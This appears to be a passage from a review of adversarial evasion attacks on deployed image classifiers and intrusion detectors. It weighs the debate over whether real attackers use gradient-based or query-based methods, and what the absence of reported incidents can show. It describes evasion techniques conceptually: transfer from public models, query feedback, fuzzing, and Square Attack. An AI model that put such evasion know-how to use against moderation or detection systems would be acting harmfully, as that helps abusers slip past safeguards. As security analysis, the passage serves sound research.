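The figure of 7.2 queries is hardly comparable with the similar medians for GFCS because the permitted changes have almost nothing in common. The last two rows are more informative to compare. Both searches had the same query budget, and feedback raised the success rate by 12 percentage points while nearly halving the number of queries. None of the tests on Google's service or Imagga described above isolates the effect of the scores this clearly. Jev also returns a probability for every option, so some deployed systems do give attackers complete scores.

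### Would a real attacker bother?

In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023) argue that abundant evidence from practice shows attackers using simple tactics against systems that rely on machine learning. Several co-authors worked at Meta, the Norton Research Group and the security company Robust Intelligence. Their evidence includes 100 phishing web pages that evaded detection and the entries to a 2021 contest in evading phishing detectors. Drawing on this work, Suya and colleagues say that attackers prefer cheap, effective methods that are easy to automate, and that they care more about total effort than about the number of iterations or queries.

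The argument is strongest where the attacker cannot query the system. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) applies it to network intrusion detection systems. These systems aren't designed for outsiders to query, and tight constraints on the features they examine prevent an attacker from changing them freely. The most practical attacks there are changes made without gradients, queries or any knowledge of the model.

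*Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) considers the objection that real attackers don't compute gradients. It replies that they could find adversarial examples by fuzzing, which means trying many random variations and keeping the best. Square Attack does much the same with images, also without gradients. The objection therefore applies more directly to combined attacks, which compute gradients on their surrogates, than to query-only attacks.

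The opposing view is based on how little the attacker has to build. Cai and colleagues counted 56 pretrained ImageNet classifiers in a single software library, and the CLIP models that O-Attack uses are also public. An attacker using published code doesn't need to understand gradients. *Transfer Attacks Revisited* concludes that cloud platforms should take transfer attacks more seriously because they require so few resources that even inexperienced attackers can make progress.

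This view also assumes that many deployed models have no effective defence. The high success rates on Google's service and on the multimodal models suggest that those systems were not robust to changes of the size tested. They don't show whether the providers monitored queries, though monitoring would hardly stop an attack that succeeds within three queries. Apruzzese and colleagues trace their paper to a 2022 seminar that opened with a survey of practitioners on machine-learning security. The survey's title quotes the reply "Why do so?". If many practitioners think that way, both sides could be right, since companies may not bother to defend against gradient-based attacks even if attackers rarely need to compute gradients.

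Lord and colleagues take no position on whether this setting is realistic. They argue only that anyone who takes it seriously should know how easy the attack is.

People disagree partly because they imagine different attackers. Experimenters set the perturbation budget, and an attacker who only has to mislead an automated system can often ignore it. In the Jev experiments, fixed visible edits worked about a third of the time without any search, which supports the view that attackers will try easy methods first. Someone trying to get a forbidden image past a moderator has to keep it recognisable and attractive to viewers, so an almost invisible change is worth some effort. But that person may see no scores, since a platform need only accept or reject the upload, and transfer from public models would then be more useful than query feedback.

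### What missing incidents can show

*Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) reports that Apruzzese and colleagues could not identify an attacker who computes gradients for real-world attacks. In 2026, *A No-Defense Defense* still cited them to say that there was no concrete evidence of anyone computing gradients to evade intrusion detection. Neither statement covers every query-based attack on an image service.

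Lists of incidents can also overstate criminal use. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviews published "real-world" cases, mostly from the case studies in MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems. In some, academics attacked a production system, or a simulation of one, without malice. In others, the attack would not have achieved a real attacker's goal. Like the tests on Google's service and Imagga, these cases show that an attack is possible, but not that criminals use it.

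A lack of known cases is some evidence against widespread use, because companies that fight abuse see a great deal of it and a common method would probably leave traces in their data. It is much weaker evidence against occasional use. A successful evasion appears in a service's data as an ordinary image with an ordinary label, and a company that discovers one may have no reason to publish it. If each incident had an independent 1% chance of becoming public, there would still be about a 5% chance that none of 300 incidents had.
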